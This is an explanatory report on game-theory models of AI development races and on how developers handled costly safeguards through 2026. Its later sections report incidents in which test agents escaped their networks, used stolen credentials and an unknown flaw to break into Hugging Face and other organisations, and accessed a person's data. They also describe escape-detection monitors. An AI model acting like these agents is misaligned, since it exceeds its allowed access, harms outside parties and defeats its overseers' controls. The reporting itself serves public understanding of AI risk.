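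More teams usually mean more risk, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

These results are harsh partly because the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. A state's chance of winning is

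1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where the lead is the difference in scores and m is how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time if m = 1 and 99 per cent if m = 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When the states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is stronger unless small leads nearly always decide the race, so openness about capabilities usually reduces risk.

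A closer race can sometimes be safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can deploy a technology before they understand it. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, waits until it has caught up. A hostile state that is slightly behind may deploy a risky version, and the danger to both states then falls if it catches up.

### When safety gets cheaper

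A breakthrough that makes AI safer at little cost may not reduce risk. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains why, using a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors. Suppose a company can release an AI model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, or a stronger one with a 2 per cent chance, and it chooses the first. Then a new safeguard halves both risks. The company could keep the same model and cut its risk to 0.5 per cent, but pressure from rivals may lead it to release the stronger one, which brings the risk back to 1 per cent, an effect economists call risk compensation.

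The risk could even end up higher than before, though Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice because it requires restrictive assumptions. The effect also disappears for a company that already builds the most powerful model it can, because it has no riskier model to switch to. Cheaper safety may therefore help most at the least careful companies.

Claude Fable 5 partly fits this account. Anthropic held the model back from general release until its classifiers were ready, so some of the benefit of better classifiers went into selling a stronger model. That trade may have been good for the public, but measuring how well the classifiers work can't show that it was. Showing that would require comparing the risk from Fable 5 with classifiers to the risk from whatever Anthropic would have sold if it hadn't had them.

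Cheaper computing power raises a similar question. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let companies divide computing power between performance and safety, and use θ for how much harder a model becomes to make safe as its performance improves. In one of their examples, both kinds of work follow a square-root rule, so four times the computing power gives twice the result. If a company doubles its spending on both, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of

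2^(0.5 − 0.5θ)

More resources for everyone improve the odds only if the difficulty of making models safe grows slowly enough. The odds improve by 19 per cent with θ = 0.5 and worsen by 16 per cent with θ = 1.5.

### Races that firms can slow down

In the models discussed so far, companies choose once or race for a single prize. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If either firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

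Suppose racing would make both firms' profits grow by 20 per cent a year, while waiting for safety research would halve that growth. Under the paper's formula, both firms do better by waiting if racing carries an effective disaster risk of more than 10 per cent a year. They still might not wait, because each may gain by racing while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh found that only racing is stable when the risk is low and only waiting is stable when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either can be stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

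In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research favours pacing because it shortens the wait. The risk compensation argument seems to imply the opposite because, in Trager's model, faster research makes a more dangerous product worth releasing. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' profits, so managers who also cared about harm to the public would slow down at a lower level of risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories racing from the point when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point when it surpasses human experts in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the laboratories take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent. If they keep racing but each raises the share of computing power it devotes to safety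 from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance falls only to 53.6 per cent.

These figures are not forecasts, because the 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the rivalry so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that real companies race this hard. It does help to separate two causes of the extra risk, the contest for first place and each company's neglect of the harm it might do to the others. Averaged over both orders of removing them, the contest explains 65 per cent of the extra risk. That share would be 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 per cent.

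Economists disagree about how much one cautious company can slow its rivals. UChicago Harris (2026) summarises a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which a company that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too, which can leave all the companies better off. Gan finds that rivals slow down only partly, so one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. In both models, rivals must believe the commitment, which is hard if the company can rewrite it.

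There is little behavioural evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and gave a larger immediate reward, but raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. Players took many risks even when that chance could reach 90 per cent.

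The experiment did not support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players behaved much the same whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 per cent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 players, an opponent's unsafe choice multiplied the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round by about 1.8. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about dangers that companies share.

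### When markets reward safety

Many industries compete hard without abandoning safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield asked why this might be harder in AI. A company has a commercial reason to make safe products if customers can judge their safety and will pay more for it, if courts make the company pay for harm, if regulators can punish it, or if accidents damage a reputation it needs for years. Drug companies, like AI companies, gain from reaching the market early, but these pressures stop them from cutting safety too far.

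The same pressures exist in AI, though Askell and colleagues expected them to be weaker. Customers can't inspect a neural network, and the developer and its regulator may not understand the risks much better. Many of the people harmed would not be customers. A business will soon notice if a coding agent deletes its files, but it has no easy way to learn whether the same model would help a stranger build a biological weapon. Market pressure is therefore better at fixing the first problem than the second.

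Askell and colleagues saw the second kind of problem as one that developers could solve by cooperating. Cooperation is easier when developers trust each other, gain a lot if they all hold back and lose a lot if nobody does. It is also easier when a company that keeps its word loses little if a rival cheats, and the rival gains little by cheating. These last two conditions are harder to meet when the gap between companies is narrow, because gaining a few months can put a company in the lead.

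### How a race to the top would work

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and that Anthropic has tried to make safety "something on which AI companies compete". His second essay adds that recruits influence rivals when they explain why they chose Anthropic, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence. Other companies can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its risk analyses can help outsiders oversee the industry. He compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because companies respond to these pressures without anyone directing them.

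Competition can raise safety effort even if every company cares only about money. Suppose a safety practice costs $50 million a year, and a company that lacks it loses $80 million of business to a rival that has it. The first company to adopt the practice gains $30 million. Its rival then copies the practice, because spending $50 million is better than losing $80 million. Both companies now pay for a practice that brings them no extra business, but neither drops it, because the lost business would exceed the savings.

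If the practice attracted only $40 million of business, no company would adopt it for the money. If customers disliked it, as they may dislike refusals, companies would compete to get rid of it. Competition can therefore raise a company's effort on some safety practices and lower it on others. It is most likely to raise effort on practices that are cheap and easy to see.

Mowshowitz thinks the recruiting effect usually has good results, though it could mislead competitors. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise whatever Anthropic values, so a competitor who hears that praise may overestimate how much recruits care.

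### What has spread

Several safety practices have moved through the industry in the way Amodei describes, but each has at least one other plausible cause.

| Practice | Early example | Who followed | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards | OpenAI, for GPT-4 in March 2023 | Anthropic and other developers | State laws now require reports on new models |
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI in three months, Google DeepMind in eight, then the companies that signed at Seoul | Government summits, later state laws |
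| Classifiers for biological weapons | Anthropic, for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 | OpenAI, for ChatGPT agent in July 2025 | Both companies' models were nearing dangerous levels |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic's pledge, September 2026 | OpenAI, the same month | The Hugging Face break-in |

Embedded evaluators are the best evidence that competition can raise safety effort (a "race to the top"), because no law required them. But OpenAI then gave evaluators less access than an employee has, so the practice did not spread as far as the promise to adopt it.

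The classifiers are weaker evidence because OpenAI is unlikely to have designed and built its system in the two months after Anthropic launched one, and OpenAI's own framework already required safeguards for a model at that level. A later technique may be a better example. Anthropic published a method of screening conversations by monitoring a model's internal activity, and OpenAI used a similar approach for Astra, though it may have either copied the method or reached the same idea independently.

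Loosened commitments have spread too. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic have each dropped or weakened a threshold, risk category or promise, and the 2025 frameworks of both Anthropic and OpenAI had clauses about careless rivals. No company is known to have cited another's retreat as its reason, and they may all have been responding to the same commercial pressure. The same doubt applies to most of the good practices in the table, so if imitation explains those improvements, it may have contributed to the retreats as well.

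SaferAI's ratings are a rough measure of how much companies copy each other. A company that combined its peers' best provisions would have scored three times the median, so most companies had not used good ideas that a competitor had already published. Nearly all of them had copied the idea of having a framework, which outsiders can easily see, but many had not copied the details.

Competitive pressure to raise safety effort also seems weak across borders. Chinese developers publish safety results for very few of their models, though they may run tests that they don't publish. One would expect weak pressure across borders if it comes largely from companies competing for the same recruits, customers and press coverage.

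### Setting an example from the front

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing on both capability and safety. He argues that it tries to lead in capability so that its example on safety will carry more weight, and that other companies respond by racing harder on both. He considers even Anthropic's safety standard badly inadequate, so he thinks the added safety effort doesn't justify the faster capability race. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still push others to improve their safety.

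Amodei anticipated much of this in the essay that Mowshowitz was answering. He calls the trade-off "a real tension" and says Anthropic has made mistakes in handling it. He maintains that a company trailing its rivals can still influence them, though less powerfully. To address the danger of speed, he argues that companies should slow down now. He thinks slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks ahead.

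The disagreement is partly about quantities that nobody has measured. In Gan's scenario, finishing the dangerous period one month sooner would add about 6 per cent to the cumulative hazard. If Anthropic's presence at the frontier had that effect, its influence on safety would have to remove at least as much hazard to offset it. Amodei reports that competitors became interested in particular practices, but he doesn't estimate how much those practices reduced risk or how much Anthropic sped up its rivals.

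Jensen and colleagues found that helping one developer can make a disaster very unlikely if the help is so large that nobody else can compete, because the favoured developer can then concentrate on safety. But helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes things worse. In their model, being safety-conscious means believing that safety is expensive to achieve, which isn't quite what people mean when they call Anthropic careful. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that any lead for the more careful company is good for everyone.

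### Which assumptions fit 2026

The leading American companies are said to be only a few months apart, which fits the pessimistic models well. In the two-team race model, a small advantage leaves the leader little room for safety. There are also about five frontier laboratories, and in most of the models risk rises with the number of competitors.

The single finish line in *Racing to the Precipice* fits AI companies less well. Askell and colleagues noted that these companies might instead be in a perpetual race, in which each tries to stay ahead without ever winning outright. A company that loses customers to a rival's model can try to win them back with its own model a few months later, so it has less reason to risk everything on one release. Automated AI research could change that. Amodei believes that AI's growing ability to build its successors has made progress much faster since about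 the summer of 2026. If that lets a lead of a few months grow quickly, being first will matter far more, and the race will look more like one with a single finish line.

Companies can test each other's released models, but they know much less about models used only internally. Fudenberg and Koh found that delays in observing a rival's progress make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about information, but the teams in their model choose a level of safety once and can't react to each other. Developers in 2026 release models every few months and can react, so openness about internal models would probably do more good than harm.

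In the original model, only the winner can cause a disaster. The agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that a company can do damage during testing, whether or not it is ahead. Even a leader that spends heavily on safety therefore can't protect itself from a rival's accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's carelessness matters more, so the outlook is worse than the original model suggests.

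The models are also built on the assumption that safety slows a company down, which is true of only some safeguards. Monitoring takes up computing power and broad biology filters turn away paying researchers, but training an agent to stay within its instructions can make it easier to sell. Competition gives a developer a reason to improve that training, but much less reason to monitor the agents it uses internally or to block a weapons request that no customer will hear about.

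## What developers did when safeguards cost time or revenue

A company's record is the best available evidence of how it treats a costly safeguard. To judge that record, outsiders need to know what the company promised, what keeping the promise would cost, what the company did, and who else can check. The cost is usually the hardest to find out. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a blog post from June 2026, gives the sceptics' view in its title. Taken literally, the claim can't be disproved, because any company that keeps a promise could evidently afford to. To test it, someone has to estimate the cost separately and check whether expensive safeguards survived as well as cheap ones.

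### Lapses in 2024 and 2025

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for its model GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers of OpenAI's most powerful models now had days for work that had once taken months. OpenAI responded that automation had made its testing more efficient.

Also in April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published its model card, a shorter kind of system card, about three weeks later, although it had promised public reports on significant new models. Neither document would have taken much work to write, so even promises that are easy to keep can lapse if a company cares more about the launch date.

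Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described a similar lapse in May 2025. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests to warn that a model was getting close to ASL-4. It then released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 without publishing those tests. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company later added that its current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Anthropic's main list of policy changes did not mention that it had dropped the original promise, though a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

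### The Pentagon's demand

In February 2026 the Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, demanded that the company drop its remaining limits on military use of Claude, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The administration told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to defence contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon almost immediately. Anthropic sued, and each side won at least one of the first court rulings.

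By April the government had a reason to reconsider its attempt to remove Anthropic's products. Mowshowitz remarked in *Claude Mythos* that the attempt was under way just as the company had built a model that could find serious flaws in nearly all the world's software. Later that month, *AI #165* reported that relations were improving, partly because of that model.

Outsiders can verify this refusal more easily than any other decision in the record, because the other side publicly confirmed it. Anthropic kept the limits and lost the business to a competitor. But the dispute was about what one large customer could do with the model. A company could keep limits on such a customer, and be admired for it, while loosening a classifier that annoys millions of paying users.

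### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. On 7 April, it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to sell to the public. According to University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic gave the model to selected technology companies under Project Glasswing so that defenders could fix their software before attackers had anything comparable.

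No published threshold required Anthropic to withhold Mythos from the public. Anthropic had dropped cybersecurity as a category from its framework in February, so it was adding a safeguard it had not promised. Mowshowitz could think of only one earlier model that its developer had at first withheld from the public entirely, OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had acted on a general worry about what GPT-2 might do, whereas Anthropic could point to flaws that Mythos had already found.

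In a reply to Nathan Calvin on 21 October, Amodei said that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). The full four-month wait overstates the sacrifice, because every model needs some preparation before release. If ordinary testing would have taken six weeks, the extra wait was about two and a half months, but only Anthropic knows when the model was ready.

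Other companies can confirm the reason for the delay but not its length. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, worked with Anthropic throughout the year and said that each new Claude model left fewer and subtler bugs to find. By October, Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Glasswing's members therefore had a head start of up to six months over anyone relying on GLM-5.3.

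Restricting access to Mythos did not keep out all unauthorized users. Mowshowitz noted in April that people from an online forum had gained access, and Tech Trenches dates the intrusion to the day of the announcement.

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back a public release can be a mistake, because a wide gap between a company's internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand the technology and react in time. Intervening only at public release could also be too late if the danger comes from a model already in use inside the company. This objection is weaker for Mythos than for a secret model, since Anthropic described Mythos at length and let outsiders use it. Still, a company should get less credit for delaying a release if its own staff keep using the model as before.

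### After the Hugging Face breach

In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face detected an intruder in its data-processing systems. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible and had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that a swarm of agents had escaped its network while looking for answers to a test.

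OpenAI's rivals soon reported break-ins of their own. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. Meta followed on 5 August, blaming a mistake in the set-up of tests run by Irregular, an outside security company. Google's models had broken into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.

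OpenAI paused training in August in response to the new risks. It began selling GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest planned run. The pause therefore delayed later models more clearly than it delayed Astra, though nobody outside OpenAI knows when Astra would otherwise have gone on sale.

Limiting Astra's cyber functions probably cost OpenAI more in immediate sales. Security companies would pay for a model that writes working exploits, but OpenAI restricted nearly all of that ability to vetted users. Ordinary customers can check this limit by asking Astra to write a working exploit and seeing whether it refuses.

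On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Eight days later, news emerged that OpenAI had halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that the company's researchers had raised concerns, and that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

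Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra is OpenAI's most expensive known decision of the year, because the company gave up a flagship product that was almost ready. It limited the loss by releasing GPT-6.1 Sol, another model in the same series. The cost depends on how many customers would have paid more for Astra than for Sol, and for how long. That period may be short, since by late October Mowshowitz was already looking ahead to version 6.2 of both models. Outsiders can see that Astra is not on sale, but they have to rely on OpenAI's account of the test results behind the decision.

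Anthropic also slowed down, pausing reinforcement learning in its higher-risk training environments and suspending some cybersecurity tests. Suspending the tests makes an accident during testing less likely, but the company also learns less about what its models can do.

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Pretraining researchers also worked on safeguards. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual work. The 150 engineers were just under 3 per cent of the company's September headcount of about 5,300, but a much larger share of the staff who build products.

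According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic also blocked most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. It built a monitor that stops a task when a model seems to be trying to escape its test environment. Safety experts welcomed the new controls and pauses, though some said more was needed. Axios noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development.

Meta and Google disclosed less about the time or revenue they had lost to safety. In September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, but he implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Outsiders can't estimate how much time or revenue Meta lost to the delay without knowing its original schedule.

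Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September with restricted access, and Mowshowitz still described it as in an evaluation period four weeks later. Freedom Bunker, a partisan outlet hostile to Amodei's plan, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and 18 November. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. If the count is right, Google released a frontier model roughly every nine days while its rivals were announcing delays. With those other models to sell, Google would have lost much less revenue by restricting Argon.

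### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's decisions in the autumn are the most recent and best documented case, and they overlapped with its preparations to sell shares to the public.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic confidentially files a draft prospectus |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
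| 26 October | Its public prospectus discloses a delay to pretraining |
| 9 November | It releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | Its shares begin trading |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay of at least six weeks, a hold on some releases and a 14-day rule |

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, for its next frontier model from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes Amodei saying the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents". Business Today's *Why Anthropic is slowing down its next AI model* notes that smaller research and development projects will continue.

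Anthropic is using the time mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, including some of its senior technical leaders. It has built tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Before using a major new training technique, its researchers now assess whether it would make a model harder to monitor.

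The hold on releases is a separate measure, although some news reports treated the two as one. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed some launches because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The company also limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This partly answers the AI Futures Notes objection, since the delay also affected Anthropic's own staff. Amodei did not name the models or give an end date for the hold.

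The 14-day rule, which keeps a newly trained frontier model out of capability research for its first two weeks, may delay research less than it appears to. If safety tests would have kept a new model away from researchers for ten days anyway, the rule adds only four days.

### What six weeks is worth

Amodei called the pretraining delay "very substantial", given how close together the leading American companies are. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up almost half of that lead.

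METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, the six-week delay is equivalent to twelve weeks of progress at the 2025 pace. METR's range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, which puts the equivalent between about 8 and 18 weeks.

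These figures are upper limits, because Anthropic kept working. Its researchers can still improve the training method, put existing models through more reinforcement learning, and reassign the computing power set aside for the run. Anthropic could also easily afford to wait for the delayed model's revenue. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

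*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a critical essay on LessWrong, considers a larger pause that Anthropic might need in future. CA23 believes Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it can control, and plans to stop there and spend its lead on alignment research. On present evidence, CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would have less time for the hardest part of the work than it is now spending to prepare for a single training run.

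### What investors learned first

Anthropic had already disclosed much of the 30 November announcement in its prospectus on 26 October, which said it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the prospectus listed the delay among its risk factors and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. The headline is misleading, since Anthropic postponed the start of a run rather than halting one. This is almost certainly the same delay that was announced on 30 November, because the dates and reasons match.

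The same document revealed that four Anthropic models had reached real computer systems during test sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, because an outside partner had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. In one case, an early version of a model working on an impossible task found a stored password, used it to take control of another organisation's system, and then accessed an individual's personal data. Anthropic had told the affected parties, but it first told the public in a document written for investors.

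The prospectus carries some weight as evidence because a false statement in it would create legal risk under securities law. For that reason Tech Trenches, though scornful about the delay, accepts that Anthropic moved something, but it objects that nobody else can check the rest. Outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see pretraining begin in January, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule is also hard to check, because Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research, and it has announced no public log of what each new model works on.

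Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap. Johnson reports that METR, SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture now have people embedded at Anthropic. Evaluators could confirm the planned start date from internal records and check which jobs used a new model in its first two weeks, but Anthropic would have to give them access and let them publish their findings.

*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) describes an earlier draft of the prospectus, which Reuters saw in September. In the draft, Anthropic wrote that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models was inherent to staying at the frontier, and that revenue depended on them. It said that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, though it believed the market would reward trustworthy systems. It gave no figure for that spending. In one sample week in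 July, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety.

Mowshowitz concluded from the public version that Anthropic would not slow frontier development alone and was playing down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Yet the company had already decided on the six-week delay. It may have considered that delay a reasonable precaution, but thought a real slowdown would have to last much longer and include its competitors.

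### A new release during the slowdown

Fable 5.2 went on sale ten days before the flotation and three weeks before Amodei announced that releases were on hold. The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO* reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra on a software development test by 49.1 to 42.8 per cent. The model was also 20 per cent cheaper than Fable 5.1.

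Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's early figures, which show that the new model also blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60 per cent fewer in cybersecurity and 40 per cent fewer in biology. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have been for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones.

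To show whether that is true, Anthropic would need to publish how often each version missed a known attack, because the number of blocks isn't enough. Suppose Fable 5.1 had blocked 100 requests, 10 of them dangerous. Fable 5.2 would block 45. It might still stop all 10 dangerous requests and have 55 fewer false alarms, or it might let 5 of them through and have 50 fewer. Customers would notice little difference between the two.

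Relaxing the blocks on 9 November does not necessarily contradict declaring the classifiers inadequate on 30 November. Amodei was talking about the standard that more capable models need, and classifiers that are good enough for Fable 5.2 may not be good enough for its successor. But he did not say what either standard was, so nobody can tell how close Fable 5.2 came to missing its own.

Anthropic deliberately limited some of the new models' AI research skills to the level of Opus 5.5 during training, according to Mynavi News' *「Claude Fable 5.2」「Mythos 5.2」発表 性能と速度を向上、API料金は20％引き下げ* (2026). Most customers would hardly notice this limit, but it might affect Anthropic itself. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's business will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over more of the work of building AI.

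Anthropic keeps customers' data so that it can monitor conversations for misuse, and this safeguard seems to have lost it business. Some companies will use a model only if its developer keeps none of their data. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter, when revenue still grew by 45 per cent in three months. Anthropic is now testing automatic monitoring of records that stay on the customer's own systems. If this works, it can win those customers and still monitor for misuse.

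### Why they slowed down

Incidents explain OpenAI's behaviour better than Anthropic's. Each of OpenAI's pauses came soon after an agent had escaped, or after the company decided that a model might be far more dangerous than expected. Anthropic held back Mythos months before the Hugging Face breach, and Fortune dates the first transfers of engineers to April, three months before Anthropic discovered its own break-ins. Amodei denies that any incident caused the pretraining delay. He has an obvious interest in denying it, but the company had already disclosed worse things in its prospectus.

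Governments pressured companies both to drop safeguards and to add them. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping a safeguard, but later in the year officials were more likely to punish a company for lacking one. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and House Democrats promised to make AI regulation a priority after the midterm elections. Anthropic had disclosed its delay before either the lawsuit or the elections, so neither can have caused the delay directly. Amodei's essay was mainly a proposal for legislation, so Anthropic may have expected stricter rules and wanted to influence them.

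Tech Trenches suspects that reputation matters more. The post lists several of Anthropic's warnings about AI and finds that each came close to a product launch or financing event, though its author admits having no proof that anyone planned this. The timing is weaker evidence of planning than it seems, because Anthropic had so many such events. Between 1 September and 30 November, it released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, published its prospectus and listed its shares. About 88 per cent of the days in that period were within eleven days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have looked well timed too.

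Anthropic disclosed the delay to the run as a risk, and presented it as a strength only after the flotation had raised $81 billion. This suggests that the aim was not to impress investors, since the company would then probably have advertised the decision before selling them shares. It could still gain from a better reputation among lawmakers, recruits and customers. It also had reason to care about its share price, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value had fallen from $2 trillion on the first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion.

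The shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Funds that track MSCI's share indexes had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it, so the essay's effect on the price is unknown. Investors at least did not treat six weeks as a serious loss.

Developers sometimes gave up more than a company interested only in the next quarter's revenue probably would have. Anthropic gave up government business in February and part of its lead in the spring, and OpenAI withdrew its best new model shortly before launch. Much of what happened in the autumn, however, is consistent with companies delaying only when they lose little by it. Anthropic postponed a training run whose product was months away and released Fable 5.2, OpenAI shelved one model and sold a related one, and Google restricted Argon while launching other models.

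In the table, "kept" means a company maintained an existing limit under pressure, and "added" means it adopted a measure that no earlier promise clearly required. The costs are rough judgements because no developer has published a full account of what a safeguard cost.

| | Developer and safeguard | Likely cost of the safeguard | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kept** | Anthropic: limits on military use, February 2026 | Federal contracts and some defence sales | The Pentagon, the courts and the public |
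| **Loosened** | OpenAI: time for safety tests, 2024 and 2025 | Later launches | Testers who took part |
| | OpenAI: no system card for GPT-4.1, April 2025 | Staff time | Anyone |
| | Google: late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, spring 2025 | Staff time, perhaps a later launch | Anyone |
| | Anthropic: promise to define ASL-4 in advance, by May 2025 | Staff time | Anyone who compares the versions |
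| | Anthropic: promise to pause whatever rivals do, February 2026 | Possibly its place at the frontier | Anyone who compares the versions |
| | Anthropic: fewer blocks on Fable, August and November 2026 | Frustrated customers | Customers see the blocks; only Anthropic can count missed attacks |
| **Added** | Anthropic: Mythos held back until June 2026 | Part of a lead of several months | Release dates are public; the February date is not |
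| | OpenAI: training pauses, August and September 2026 | Weeks of work on later models | OpenAI |
| | OpenAI: limits on Astra's cyber functions, September 2026 | Some sales to security companies | Customers |
| | OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | Sales of a flagship model | Anyone can see that it is not on sale, but not why |
| | Anthropic: paused training environments and reassigned staff, 2026 | Slower training and fewer new features | Anthropic |
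| | Meta: Muse model delayed, by September 2026 | Unknown | Meta |
| | Google: restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Some early sales, offset by other models | Customers |
| | Anthropic: pretraining delayed, autumn 2026 | At most six weeks of its lead so far | Anthropic, and embedded evaluators if it lets them |
| | Anthropic: hold on some general releases, November 2026 | Later revenue, amount unknown | Anthropic, and embedded evaluators if it lets them |
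| | Anthropic: 14-day rule, November 2026 | Up to two weeks of a new model's help | Anthropic, and embedded evaluators if it lets them |
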